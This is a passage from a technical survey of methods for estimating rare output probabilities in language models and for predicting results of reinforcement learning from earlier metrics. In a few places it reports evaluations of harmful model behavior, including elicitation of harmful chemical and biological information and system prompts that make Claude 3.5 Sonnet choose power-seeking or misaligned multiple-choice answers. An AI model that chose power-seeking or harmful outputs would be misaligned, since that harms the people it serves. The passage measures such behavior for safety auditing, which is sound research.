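Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested both methods on ten tasks, using GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. They measured the true success rate with 100 complete runs per task and ran each milestone 100 times, starting from the agent's own successful attempts. When a complete run counted as a success only if it passed every milestone, the milestone estimate agreed with the true rate on nine tasks. On the tenth, the agent succeeded once in 100 complete runs, while the upper limit of the milestone estimate was 0.3%. This is weak evidence against the method, because a success rate of 0.3% would produce at least one success in 100 runs about a quarter of the time.

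The results were worse when only the final answer counted. The true rate was above the interval on seven of the ten tasks. Two of these misses were well within the sampling error of 100 runs, with true rates of 25% and 76% against upper limits of 23.2% and 75.3%. Others were much larger. On a task that involved searching through folders of puzzles, the agent reached the right answer in 79% of runs, but the milestone estimate was 39%, because many successful runs did not follow the prescribed route. All but one of the tasks had a success rate of at least 25%, so the test provides little evidence about rare successes.

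Expert best-of-N underestimated every task because its formula gives a step a factor of 1/2 even when the first continuation is fine. In one task, the agent only had to submit 1 and keep doubling it through eight milestones. It succeeded 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%, the product of eight factors of 1/2. Højmark and colleagues treat the method as importance sampling with the wrong weights. The factor for a step should be the probability that the model makes progress on its own. If 14 of 16 proposed continuations would work, that probability is about 0.88. An expert could estimate it by marking all 16, but would have to read much more.

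Prepared starting states cause a subtler error. If an agent understands a two-stage task in 5% of runs, passes both stages when it does, and fails both when it doesn't, its true success probability is 5%. But a fresh run that starts the second stage from a prepared state also succeeds 5% of the time, so multiplying the two stages' success rates gives 0.25%. Starting the second stage from the agent's own successful attempts at the first avoids the error, because those attempts already include the understanding that made them succeed.

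In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) use an example of this kind to show how much conclusions from milestone results depend on assumptions. They reanalyzed a task from the 2024 evaluation in which Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. For a 97.5% upper limit, they considered every set of success rates that would produce forty failures at least 2.5% of the time. The product of the four rates is largest when they are equal, which gives 1 − 0.025^(1/40), or 8.8%, per milestone. The upper limit on the probability of completing all four in one trial is therefore 0.088^4, or about 0.006%.

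Forty failures in complete runs would support an upper limit of 8.8% on the success probability. The reduction to 0.006% comes entirely from assuming that the agent must pass the milestones in order and that, whatever has happened before, its chance of passing each one is no higher than from the prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the link between prepared and real states the transport assumption and note that the milestone runs don't test it.

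They also calculated how many attempts at single milestones an agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, a simple bound gives a limit of 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof raises it to 185. The limit drops to ten if the agent keeps each milestone it has passed. A process that saves its progress can therefore have a substantial chance of success even when the estimate for one complete trial is very low.

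### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Written responses seldom have natural milestones, so sequential Monte Carlo scores each partial response instead. It extends many partial responses in parallel, periodically copying the promising ones and dropping the others. In the twisted version that Zhao and colleagues adapted to language models, the score is a twist, a learned function ψ of the prompt and the text so far. The ideal twist is proportional to the probability that the base model will succeed if it continues from that point.

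Each new token gives a partial response the weight

(base probability of the token / sampling probability of the token) × (new ψ / previous ψ)

The procedure then resamples the partial responses in proportion to these weights. At the last token, the judge's verdict of 0 or 1 replaces the new ψ. To estimate p(x), the procedure averages the weights at each step and multiplies these averages together.

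In the earlier version of the missing-paper example, the model begins with "No" 2% of the time, succeeds 10% of the time after "No", and never succeeds after "The". Suppose we sample 1,000 partial responses from the base model, with ψ equal to 1 at the start, 0.1 after "No" and 0 after "The". About 20 begin with "No" and get a weight of 0.1, while the rest get 0, so the average weight is 0.002. Resampling replaces the other 980 with copies of these 20, and about 100 of the resulting 1,000 go on to succeed. Each success has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and each failure has a weight of 0, so the average is 1. The estimated success probability is the product of the two averages, 0.002 × 1 = 0.002.

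If the twist after "No" were wrongly set to 0.05, the first average would be 0.001 and the second would be 2, so their product would still be 0.002. A poor twist makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as ψ is positive wherever success is possible.

The twists can also guide the sampling: if the procedure draws each token in proportion to its base probability times ψ, all 1,000 responses begin with "No" from the outset. To train the twists, Zhao and colleagues raise ψ on the beginnings of successful responses and lower it on the beginnings that the current twists favor. When they have no exact successes, they use weighted samples instead, so early training depends on finding something close to a success.

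### Lower and upper bounds on the log-probability

Because the logarithm is concave, the logarithm of an unbiased estimate of p(x) is on average at most log p(x), which gives a lower bound. Zhao and colleagues add an upper bound that requires one exact sample from the base model's successes. They place this sample among the partial responses and copy it at least once at every resampling step. This raises the estimates so that the average of their logarithms is at least log p(x).

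The same bounds apply to importance sampling without intermediate steps. For types A and B above, with 100 draws per run, they correspond to probabilities of about 0.00034 and 0.00068, on either side of the true 0.0005. With 1,000 draws, they narrow to 0.00048 and 0.00052. A wide gap between the bounds is a sign that the estimate is unreliable. Both bounds hold for averages over many runs, so a single run can fall outside them.

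The upper bound is most useful when successes are rare, but that is also when it is hardest to get. It requires an exact sample, which has to come from the base model's own distribution of successes, so an expert's demonstration or a success drawn from a helper won't work. The straightforward way to get one is to sample from the base model until something succeeds. Zhao and colleagues note that this can take hundreds of thousands of samples in their main test, in which TinyStories, a very small model trained on children's stories, had to produce a story that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic.

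In that test, plain sampling generally produced no toxic stories at the sample sizes tried. Sampling from the base model and resampling with learned twists gave tight bounds with enough samples. Using the twists to choose the tokens gave tight bounds with orders of magnitude fewer samples, and resampling then made no difference. These sample counts don't include training the twists, which a developer would have to repeat for a new behavior.

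### Splitting without training

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids that training by borrowing a method from physical simulation. The method starts with N partial responses sampled from the base model, each with weight 1/N. At each checkpoint, it sorts them into bins by some sign of progress, such as the model's activations, and gives each bin about the same number of copies. The copies in a bin share its total weight equally. The estimate is the sum of the successful responses' final weights.

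Suppose that after 20 tokens, 96 of 100 responses to the missing-paper request look like the start of an invented summary, and four look hesitant. Each group gets 50 copies, so each copy has a weight of 0.0192 in the first group and 0.0008 in the second. A hesitant copy that ends in an honest answer adds 0.0008 to the estimate, and a copy from the first group that unexpectedly does so adds 0.0192.

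This method differs from milestones in the second case. It still counts a success by an unexpected route, so Liu and colleagues can prove that the estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins. A poor choice raises the variance, especially when one bin contains partial responses with very different chances of success. Most runs then miss the rare route, which has a large weight, as happens with a helper that rarely samples such a route.

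All the tokens come from the base model, so a developer who later tightens the definition of success can judge the same responses again and keep their weights. A helper built for the old definition might rarely produce successes under the new one. Liu and colleagues report that their method is more efficient than plain sampling on several safety tasks, with both small and large models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also uses splitting, but on a model's internal activations, to address the problem of rare outputs across many prompts.

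### Checks where the probability is known

A developer can test an estimation method on behaviors common enough to count before relying on it for behaviors that nobody has observed. Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling this way on 313 harmful requests and five safety-trained models. They compared estimates from 1,000 weighted samples per request with counts from 10,000 plain samples, and the two agreed closely on most requests. Overall, they report that importance sampling matched the plain counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

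The check gets weaker as the behavior gets rarer. At a probability of 0.0001, a batch of 10,000 plain samples contains no success 37% of the time, so even a perfect estimate would often disagree with the count. Agreement at 0.01 or 0.001 also doesn't guarantee that the helper covers the successes on a harder prompt, where most successes may be different kinds of response.

For the missing paper, the developer could start with an easier wording on which the base model succeeds about 1% of the time. Ten thousand plain samples would give a standard error of about a tenth of that rate. The developer would then run the rare-event method on this wording perhaps 20 times, each with the budget planned for the hard prompt. A single run that misses a type of success looks precise, but 20 runs will probably include some with a much higher estimate.

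A second check works however rare success is. The developer can calculate the exact probability that the base model begins a response with a particular sequence of tokens, even if that probability is one in a billion. If success is defined as starting with any of five dissimilar openings, none of which begins with another, its probability is the sum of the five openings' probabilities. If a method's estimate is much lower than this sum, the method is probably missing some of the openings. This check tests the weights and the coverage, but not the judge.

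Judge errors need a separate check, because importance sampling estimates how often the judge would accept the base model's responses, whether rightly or wrongly. In the example with types A and B, the helper fails 49% of the time and the base model fails almost always, so a failed response has an average weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly accepts one such response in 100 draws, it adds 0.02 to the estimate, forty times the true probability. With a false-positive rate of 1%, at least one such error would occur in about 39% of runs. The accepted responses with the largest weights affect the estimate most, so a person should read those first.

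## Estimating rare outputs across many prompts

The methods so far estimate p(x) for one prompt at a time. A training set may contain 100,000 prompts, and a behavior that almost never appears on most of them can still be common on a few. To find out how many such prompts there are, the developer has to treat the prompt as random too and estimate how often the behavior appears across the distribution of prompts.

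The answer matters because training can start from whatever successes occur, and progress on some prompts can spread to others. If one prompt in 2,000 has a success probability of 10% and the rest have practically none, a set of 100,000 contains about 50 useful prompts. Eight responses to one of these prompts will include at least one success about 57% of the time. A developer who tested only 500 prompts would have a 78% chance of missing all the useful ones and might wrongly conclude that there are no successes to train on.

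A figure for the whole distribution doesn't replace p(x), because it doesn't show whether a particular request, such as the one about the missing paper, is among the 50. The two measures can conflict if the model always outputs its most likely token instead of sampling. The missing-paper prompt would then count as a failure even though p(x) is 0.002, because "No" is only the second most likely first word.

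### Four methods for single tokens

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a version of the problem small enough that estimates could be checked. They defined a random process that generates prompts, picked a target token, and asked how often the target is the model's most likely next token. The model always chooses its most likely token, so all the randomness comes from the prompt. They wanted to estimate the risk of very rare bad outputs, but the same mathematics applies to good ones.

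Two of the four methods use importance sampling, but the helper distribution generates prompts instead of responses. It favors prompts that raise the target token's logit, which is the score the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling adjusts the tokens of the prompt separately. It uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit, and draws that token with probability proportional to

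original probability × e^(s/T)

where s is the average estimated effect and T controls how far the helper departs from the original process. The effect of a token depends on the rest of the prompt, so the method updates its estimates after each batch of prompts. It can miss combinations. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens match, for instance, no single token has much effect on its own.

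Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling can find such combinations because it weights whole prompts by e^(target logit/T). Nobody can draw from the resulting distribution directly, so the method takes a random walk through possible prompts. At each step it proposes replacing one token, again using gradients, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit prompts in the right proportions in the long run.

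Both methods return zero if they never find a prompt that produces the target. Wu and Hilton describe the extreme case of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but anyone can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. Their other two methods also estimate the target's probability without needing an input that produces it, by extrapolating from the model's behavior on ordinary prompts.

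Gaussian Logit Difference measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on random prompts, and treats these gaps as normally distributed. If the gap averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4, it must fall five standard deviations below its average for the target to have the highest logit, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. In practice, Wu and Hilton replaced the exact normal formula with a similar one and fitted its parameters to known probabilities.

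Quadratic Logit Decomposition works with the last internal activation, the vector from which the model computes its logits. It rescales the activations and splits each into a component along one chosen direction and a remainder, so that the two are uncorrelated. For this direction, it uses the shortest rescaled vector that makes the model output the target. The method then treats the components and remainders as independent and combines every component with every remainder. From 65,536 prompts it gets about 4.3 billion synthetic activations, and its estimate is the share of these that produce the target.

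If the component and the remainder contribute equally to the output, this method can detect a probability of 10^(−8) with around 10,000 prompts instead of 100 million. If the component alone determines the output, recombining them doesn't help. If the two are uncorrelated but dependent, the estimate is biased no matter how many prompts the developer uses.

### How the methods compared

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. Eight random processes generated prompts of 21 to 34 tokens, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, Python code tokens, and English or Spanish words, with each token drawn independently. To get nearly exact probabilities, they ran each model on 2^32 prompts (about 4.3 billion) from each process. They then selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5), and allowed each method about 2^16 (65,536)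 model calls. With that many calls, plain sampling would produce even the most common targets less than once on average.

Ordinary squared error is a poor way to score such estimates, because an estimate of 10^(−5) for a true value of 10^(−9) is wrong by a factor of 10,000 and still has a minute squared error. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss instead:

r − ln r − 1, where r = true probability / estimate

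The loss depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, and it is zero when the two are equal. It is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. For an estimate off by a factor of 100, the loss is 3.6 if the estimate is too high and 94 if it is too low.

It is also a proper scoring rule, which means that someone unsure of the true value minimizes their expected loss by reporting its expected value. If the truth is equally likely to be 10^(−5) or 10^(−9), the best report is about 5 × 10^(−6). Squared error on the logarithms, a common alternative, isn't proper, and the best report under it would be 10^(−7), which is fifty times lower.

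The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each estimate z to a·z^c + b. For each method and prompt process, they chose the a, b and c that minimized the loss on the known probabilities of tokens other than the one being scored. The table gives the average losses after this adjustment. It uses the best constant estimate in place of plain sampling, because plain sampling would nearly always return zero.

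| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant estimate | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Token-gradient importance sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every size, and its Metropolis–Hastings version became the best as the models grew, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. But no method was accurate. A method would get a loss of 1.48 if all its estimates were about eleven times too high, or nearly four times too low. Results also varied with the prompts. On the four-layer model, Metropolis–Hastings had a loss of 0.55 on prompts that paired letters with words ("A for American"), compared with 2.30 for the token-gradient version, but it did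 worse than the token-gradient version on Spanish words. Quadratic Logit Decomposition improved with more samples but leveled off at a higher loss than importance sampling, which suggests that its independence assumption was the main problem.

### What changes when zeros count

The adjustment formula favors methods that often return zero, because the constant b replaces each zero with a reasonable guess. A developer who already knew the true probabilities wouldn't need an estimate. Parulekar and Liu, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, therefore designed a loss that needs no such adjustment. For a true probability q and an estimate u, it is

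∫ from q to u of (t − q)·(t + ε)^(−α) dt

multiplied by q^(α − 2), so that the same relative error costs about the same at any q. The small number ε keeps the loss finite when u is zero, and α sets the relative cost of underestimates. With ε = 0, setting α to 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. Setting it to 1.5 makes an estimate ten times too low cost exactly as much as one ten times too high.

Parulekar and Liu also proposed an estimator that applies splitting to activations. It starts with 2,000 activations from randomly drawn prompts and scores each by the target's logit minus the highest other logit. It keeps the top 40%, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that takes the score below the cutoff for that top 40%. It repeats this with higher cutoffs until the target has the highest logit. The estimate is the product of the fractions that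 passed each round's cutoff, so estimating a probability of 10^(−8) takes about 20 rounds.

The following table compares average losses without any adjustment of the estimates.

| Method | α = 1.5 (1, 2 and 4 layers) | α = 2 (1, 2 and 4 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation splitting | 17; 51; 28 | 670; 20,500; 4,550 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 67; 54; 47 | 8; 2,020; 860 |
| Token-gradient importance sampling | 225; 443; 707 | 83,800; 338,000; 538,000 |
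| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling | 456; 453; 380 | 312,000; 285,000; 279,000 |

The importance sampling methods fall from first place to last because the penalty for an estimate of zero is so large. If the true probability is 10^(−7), that penalty is about 330 at α = 1.5 and about 300,000 at α = 2, with the values of ε used here. The penalties for an estimate ten times too low are only about 3 and 7.

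The best method also changes with α. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, but α = 2 penalizes overestimates only lightly. Activation splitting is closer to the truth on average, but some of its estimates are far too low, and a few of these dominate its average loss when underestimates are penalized heavily. Someone auditing a model for catastrophic behavior may reasonably prefer the method that errs high. For a desired behavior, an overestimate can lead to a wasted training run, and an underestimate can lead to unnecessary demonstrations. If those outcomes are about equally bad, an α near 1.5 is the better guide.

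Activation splitting's lead at α = 1.5 is less certain than it looks in the table. A token with a probability of 10^(−9) appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion reference prompts, so the estimate used as its true probability has a standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu dropped tokens with fewer than 20 or 50 appearances, activation splitting no longer consistently beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, particularly on the two-layer model. It kept its lead on tokens with 50 to 200 appearances. It also took 300 to 400 times as long per target.

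Its random moves also rely on a fitted approximation of how common each activation is, so it can visit activations that no prompt would produce. The choice of approximation matters most on hexadecimal prompts. In a test with 12 targets on the two-layer model, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low when the approximation was a normal distribution. Only one was that low with the heavier-tailed distribution that Parulekar and Liu adopted.

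All of these results are for a single output token from models with at most four layers, on prompts made of unrelated tokens. It isn't clear how to extend the activation methods to a long response. They rely on one activation determining the next token, but a 400-token answer depends on 400 activations, each computed from the tokens the model has written so far. Importance sampling over prompts is easier to extend. Wu and Hilton suggest drawing the prompts from another generative model and having a judge model decide whether the whole output shows the behavior, though they didn't test either change.

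### Extrapolating from a few hundred prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses much larger models and keeps p(x), which it calls the elicitation probability, in the calculation. The method measures p(x) on a small set of prompts to predict its highest value in a much larger set from the same source. This prediction depends on the easiest prompts, unlike predicting pass@k at large k, as in the earlier section, which depends on the hardest. The easiest prompts matter most when a behavior is absent on almost all prompts.

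The method converts each success probability p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score increases with p and has no upper limit. Extreme-value theory, the study of the largest values in big samples, implies under fairly general conditions that the maximum of many draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type. The share S(ψ) of prompts that score above ψ then follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale at the top of the range:

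log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. They estimate a and b by fitting this line to the ten highest scores. To find the score that one prompt in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n and solve:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Converting back gives the best of n prompts a success probability of p = e^(−e^(−ψ(n))), so −log p falls as a fixed power of n.

Suppose a developer measures 1,000 prompts and finds that one in 100 has a p of at least e^(−8), or 0.03%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least e^(−4), or 1.8%. Here −log p halves, from 8 to 4, when the prompts are ten times rarer. If this trend continues, one prompt in 10,000 should reach e^(−2), or about 14%, and one in 100,000 should reach e^(−1), or 37%. About one prompt in 6,300 should have a p above 10%, so a training set of 100,000 would contain about 16 of them, although the 1,000 measured prompts most likely contained none.

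Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for harmful information about 19 chemical and biological topics, with up to 100,000 machine-written requests per topic. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They measured 100 to 1,000 requests and used them to predict results for up to 90,000 requests, or up to 500,000 when predicting the chance of at least one success. For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to the scores of all the measured requests and called this the log-normal method. They report average errors as base-10 logarithms, which the table converts into factors.

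| Quantity predicted | Fit to the ten highest scores | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among n prompts | off by a factor of 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts with p above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one success, with one response per prompt | 19 | 330 |

The second row is the most relevant to training, since it measures how many prompts would often yield a success. Jones and colleagues used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and made these predictions only when the true share of such prompts was so small that the measured set was not expected to include one. Averaging the predictions from many small sets reduced the error factor from 6 to 2.4, so much of the error came from which prompts happened to be in each set. In the first row, 72% of predictions were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been far off.

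Most rows of the table measure something narrower than the probability of success. To save computation, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one harmful sentence for the first and last rows, and the probability of one keyword in that sentence for the second. The probability of one sentence, like the likelihood of a demonstration, leaves out every other wording that would count as a success.

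A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted successes in sampled responses, where a success was any response containing the keyword. It sampled 100 responses to each of 10,000 requests, or 500 to each on topics where very few requests produced a success. Predictions of the highest success rate among up to 10,000 requests were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 when using the highest rate in the measured set as the prediction. Predictions of the share above a threshold were again off by a factor of about 6.

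This comparison can't reveal the error from selecting prompts by their success counts, which also affected pass@k. If all 10,000 prompts had a p of exactly 1%, the best of them would probably show six or seven successes in 100 responses by luck. The method would then extrapolate from rates several times too high, and the "actual" maximum in the larger set would be too high for the same reason. Sampling new responses to the ten prompts used for the fit would show how much of their lead was luck. To reduce sampling, Jones and colleagues also suggest stopping early on prompts that clearly won't be among the highest.

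Another experiment varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions. The predicted highest probability on a question was off by about 15% on average, but the predicted share of system prompts that made the misaligned answer the more likely one was off by a factor of 11. The method also overestimated the highest probability in about three-quarters of cases. Overestimating is cautious when the behavior is harmful, but for a desired behavior it would make training look more promising than it is.

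The method assumes that the small and large sets of prompts come from the same source. A developer can ensure this by drawing the measured prompts at random from the training set. Jones and colleagues, Wu and Hilton, and Parulekar and Liu did not train the models they measured, so their papers do not test whether their estimates predict the results of training. In the example, the method would predict that the model could succeed early in training on about 16 prompts, but not whether what it learns from them would carry over to the other 99,984.

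## How well the estimates predict results after training

Most of the evidence comes from RLVR on mathematics. There, estimates made before training work well for choosing which of several models to train, but they are poor at predicting which prompts will improve.

### Choosing a model to train

Developers often fine-tune a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether choosing the fine-tuned version with the highest pass@1 gives the best model after reinforcement learning. They made many fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral NeMo 12B Instruct by varying the number of solutions and the number of passes through them (epochs), then trained each version with GRPO, sampling 16 responses to each problem. The "base models" in this study were therefore already fine-tuned, first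 by the companies that released them and then by Kang and colleagues.

Kang and colleagues tested how well pass@1, pass@64 and held-out loss, all measured before reinforcement learning, predict pass@1 after it. They averaged the final pass@1 over seven mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC, Olympiad, Minerva, the AIME from 1983 to 2024, and the 2025 AIME. They estimated pass@64 from 256 responses per problem. Held-out loss is the average negative log-likelihood the model assigns to solutions in the fine-tuning dataset that were kept out of its training.

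The table gives two measures of success. The rank correlation compares the predicted order of the models with their actual order, and is 1 if the two match and 0 if they are unrelated. R² measures how close the predicted accuracies are to the actual ones. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than using the average accuracy for every model. To calculate R², Kang and colleagues fitted a line to five models, used it to predict the accuracies of the rest, and repeated this with 100 random choices of the five.

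| Predictor | Rank correlation, Llama | Rank correlation, Mistral | R², Llama | R², Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Average of the loss and pass@64 predictions | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.72 |

Pass@64 and held-out loss both ranked the models better than pass@1 did. For Mistral, pass@64 predicted the models' order much better than their accuracies. A developer can pick the best checkpoint from the order alone, but needs the accuracy to decide whether training is worth its cost. Kang and colleagues suggest running reinforcement learning on a few checkpoints first and using the results to fit the line that predicts accuracy for the others.

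Selecting checkpoints by pass@1 can favor overtrained ones. Training for up to eight epochs on the same solutions gave a higher pass@1 than training for two, but a worse result after reinforcement learning. To see how this can happen, suppose an overtrained checkpoint solves 40% of problems with probability 0.9, another solves 80% with probability 0.3, and neither ever solves the rest. The first has the higher pass@1, at 36% against 24%, but its pass@64 is 40% and the other's is 80%. With 16 responses per problem, the second checkpoint almost always produces a success to learn from on twice as many problems. If reinforcement learning made both checkpoints reliable on the problems they can already sometimes solve, the second would solve about 80% of all problems and the first about 40%.

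Held-out loss also detects this overtraining. Over more epochs, the model's benchmark accuracy keeps improving, but its loss on unseen solutions eventually rises because it is memorizing the training solutions. Models whose held-out loss had risen gained less from reinforcement learning.

### Comparing models fine-tuned on different data

In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues kept the training procedure fixed and varied the solutions used for training. Some models trained on the shortest solutions in a collection, some on the longest, and others on random samples or mixtures. Training on short solutions raised pass@1 quickly, but those models gained less from reinforcement learning and often finished lower than models trained on solutions of varied length. Pass@64 predicted the final results better than pass@1 did. Its rank correlation with them was 0.94 for Llama and 0.98 for Mistral,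 compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for pass@1. Its R² was 0.92 for Llama and 0.98 for Mistral, compared with 0.58 and 0.73.

Held-out loss doesn't work for this comparison because it depends on the style of the solutions. If each model's loss is measured on held-out solutions from its own dataset, a model trained on short, formulaic solutions can have a low loss just because they are easy to predict. If all the models share one set of held-out solutions, the loss favors the model whose training data most resembles that set. Style also distorts the likelihood of a demonstration in these ways. Pass@64 avoids the problem because each model writes its own solutions and the checker ignores their style.

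### How far to trust these correlations

The first experiment compared only 16 starting models for Llama and 10 for Mistral. With 10 models, a rank correlation of 0.78 has a rough 95% interval of 0.3 to 0.95, and a correlation of 0.92 has one of 0.7 to 0.98. Pass@64 predicted results after training better than pass@1 did for both model families in both experiments, which is better evidence than any single figure.

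Kang and colleagues also reduced noise in the outcome by repeating reinforcement learning at least four times for each starting model, evaluating at least four checkpoints, and keeping the best result. A developer who trains only once should expect results to vary more around the predictions.

A third model, Qwen3-4B-Base, did not allow a useful test. Most versions of it had similar results after reinforcement learning, so Kang and colleagues present them as examples without correlations. When the final results hardly differ, their order is mostly noise, which no predictor can match. The case still counts against pass@1, because fine-tuning raised pass@1 substantially but improved the final result little or not at all. Some fine-tuned versions finished below the base model that went straight to reinforcement learning.

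Kang and colleagues tested only GRPO, and they name DPO among the methods that need separate study. Pass@64 is closely tied to what GRPO can learn from, but DPO can also learn from pairs in which neither response succeeds, so the same correlation may not hold for DPO.

Other studies support this. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterward. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports an extreme case within one model family, where pass@1 before reinforcement learning had a correlation of −0.75 with the highest pass@10 reached during it. Because pass@10 measures success within ten attempts, this result isn't directly comparable with Kang and colleagues' results. The paper attributes the negative correlation to a loss of entropy during fine-tuning, which leaves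 the model's responses too similar for it to explore effectively. It proposes measuring entropy before reinforcement learning to identify the affected checkpoints.

At least one laboratory already monitors pass@k for this purpose. *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on a 70-billion-parameter open model, tracks pass@k on the 2025 AIME through mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The model solved none of the problems before mid-training and had a pass@64 of over 80% by the end. Two other large base models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, had low pass rates on the same problems even with 64 attempts, although both did well on GSM8K, an easier benchmark that would have hidden the difference. The K2 team followed mid-training with fine-tuning on demonstrations rather than reinforcement learning, so the report doesn't test whether pass@k predicts the results of reinforcement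 learning.

### Predicting from pretraining loss

A developer may want a prediction even earlier, before fine-tuning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where they could train many models from scratch. They pretrained small language models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on sequences of candidate moves followed by the best line, and then trained them with GRPO on chess puzzles. The model earned a reward on a puzzle only if it found every correct move.

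Most of their runs stopped before accuracy leveled off, so they described each run by a straight line:

pass@1 after compute C = R_ref + B · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R_ref is the accuracy at C_ref, a chosen amount of reinforcement learning compute, and B is the gain in accuracy from each tenfold increase in compute. For example, if R_ref is 40% and B is 5 percentage points, the line gives 35% at a tenth of C_ref and 30% at a hundredth.

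Pretraining loss on human games that the models had not seen predicted R_ref very well, with a rank correlation of −0.93 at the lowest reference level of compute and −0.99 at the highest. Models with lower loss nearly always had a higher R_ref. The loss predicted accuracy after long reinforcement learning better than accuracy just before reinforcement learning. The slope B rose with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens (correlation 0.84), so models that had seen more games also improved faster.

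Two features of the analysis make these correlations look cleaner. R_ref comes from the fitted line, so it is an extrapolation for any run that stopped short of the reference level. Shen and colleagues also limited this analysis to puzzles of intermediate difficulty, because stronger models level off on easy ones, which makes their slopes appear too small. For this reason, they treat the relation between slope and tokens as a local trend.

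The researchers repeated the test on mathematics with a one-billion-parameter language model. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion pretraining tokens, fine-tuned each on worked solutions, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 25,000 problems. Checkpoints with lower loss again scored higher at the end of reinforcement learning, and those with more pretraining improved faster. But all 14 came from one pretraining run, in which loss fell as training continued, so any other quantity that improved steadily during that run would have predicted the results about as well. The chess models varied in size as well as training length, so they are better evidence that loss itself predicts the results.

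### When loss misleads

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) reached a less favorable conclusion in *EvoLM* after training more than 100 models with one or four billion parameters. They report that lower validation perplexity doesn't necessarily mean better answers after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, because these stages leave a model's probabilities poorly calibrated. Scores from a separate reward model correlated more closely with accuracy, at about 0.62 to 0.84 on most tasks. The scores and accuracy were measured on the same finished models, so the correlations don't show that a reward model can predict the effect of future training.

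Another of their experiments shows that two models can score almost the same before fine-tuning and differ widely after it. They compared a model trained on 40 billion tokens with a checkpoint taken at 40 billion tokens from a longer run. Only the first had completed its learning-rate schedule, which lowers the rate toward zero at the end. The models scored 49.4% and 49.1% on standard multiple-choice tests. After identical fine-tuning, the first solved 18.0% of the easiest MATH problems within 16 attempts and the second solved 9.4%. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem in their mathematics test by lowering the learning rate separately for each checkpoint.

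These findings are compatible because loss compares models fairly only under certain conditions. The chess models all learned from the same kind of games, predicted the same held-out games, and went through the same fine-tuning. Their losses differed mainly because some were larger or had trained for longer. In Kang and colleagues' first experiment, the models also shared one source of solutions. When the data, the training schedule or the stage of training differs, a gap in loss can reflect that difference instead of ability. Even when these match, the coverage profile can get worse while loss improves, because loss is an average. A developer can therefore use loss to rank checkpoints from one training recipe, but pass@k is the better comparison across recipes.

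### Predicting which prompts will improve

Duan's study, which scored demonstrations on competition problems, also tested how well such scores predict improvement on individual problems. It used two base models with 1.5 billion parameters: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on long solutions by a stronger model, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose pretraining specialized in mathematics. Duan used eight trained versions of the first and ten of the second. Sixteen of the 18 were public checkpoints from many groups, which had used different data and algorithms. Duan distilled the other two from one of the public checkpoints.

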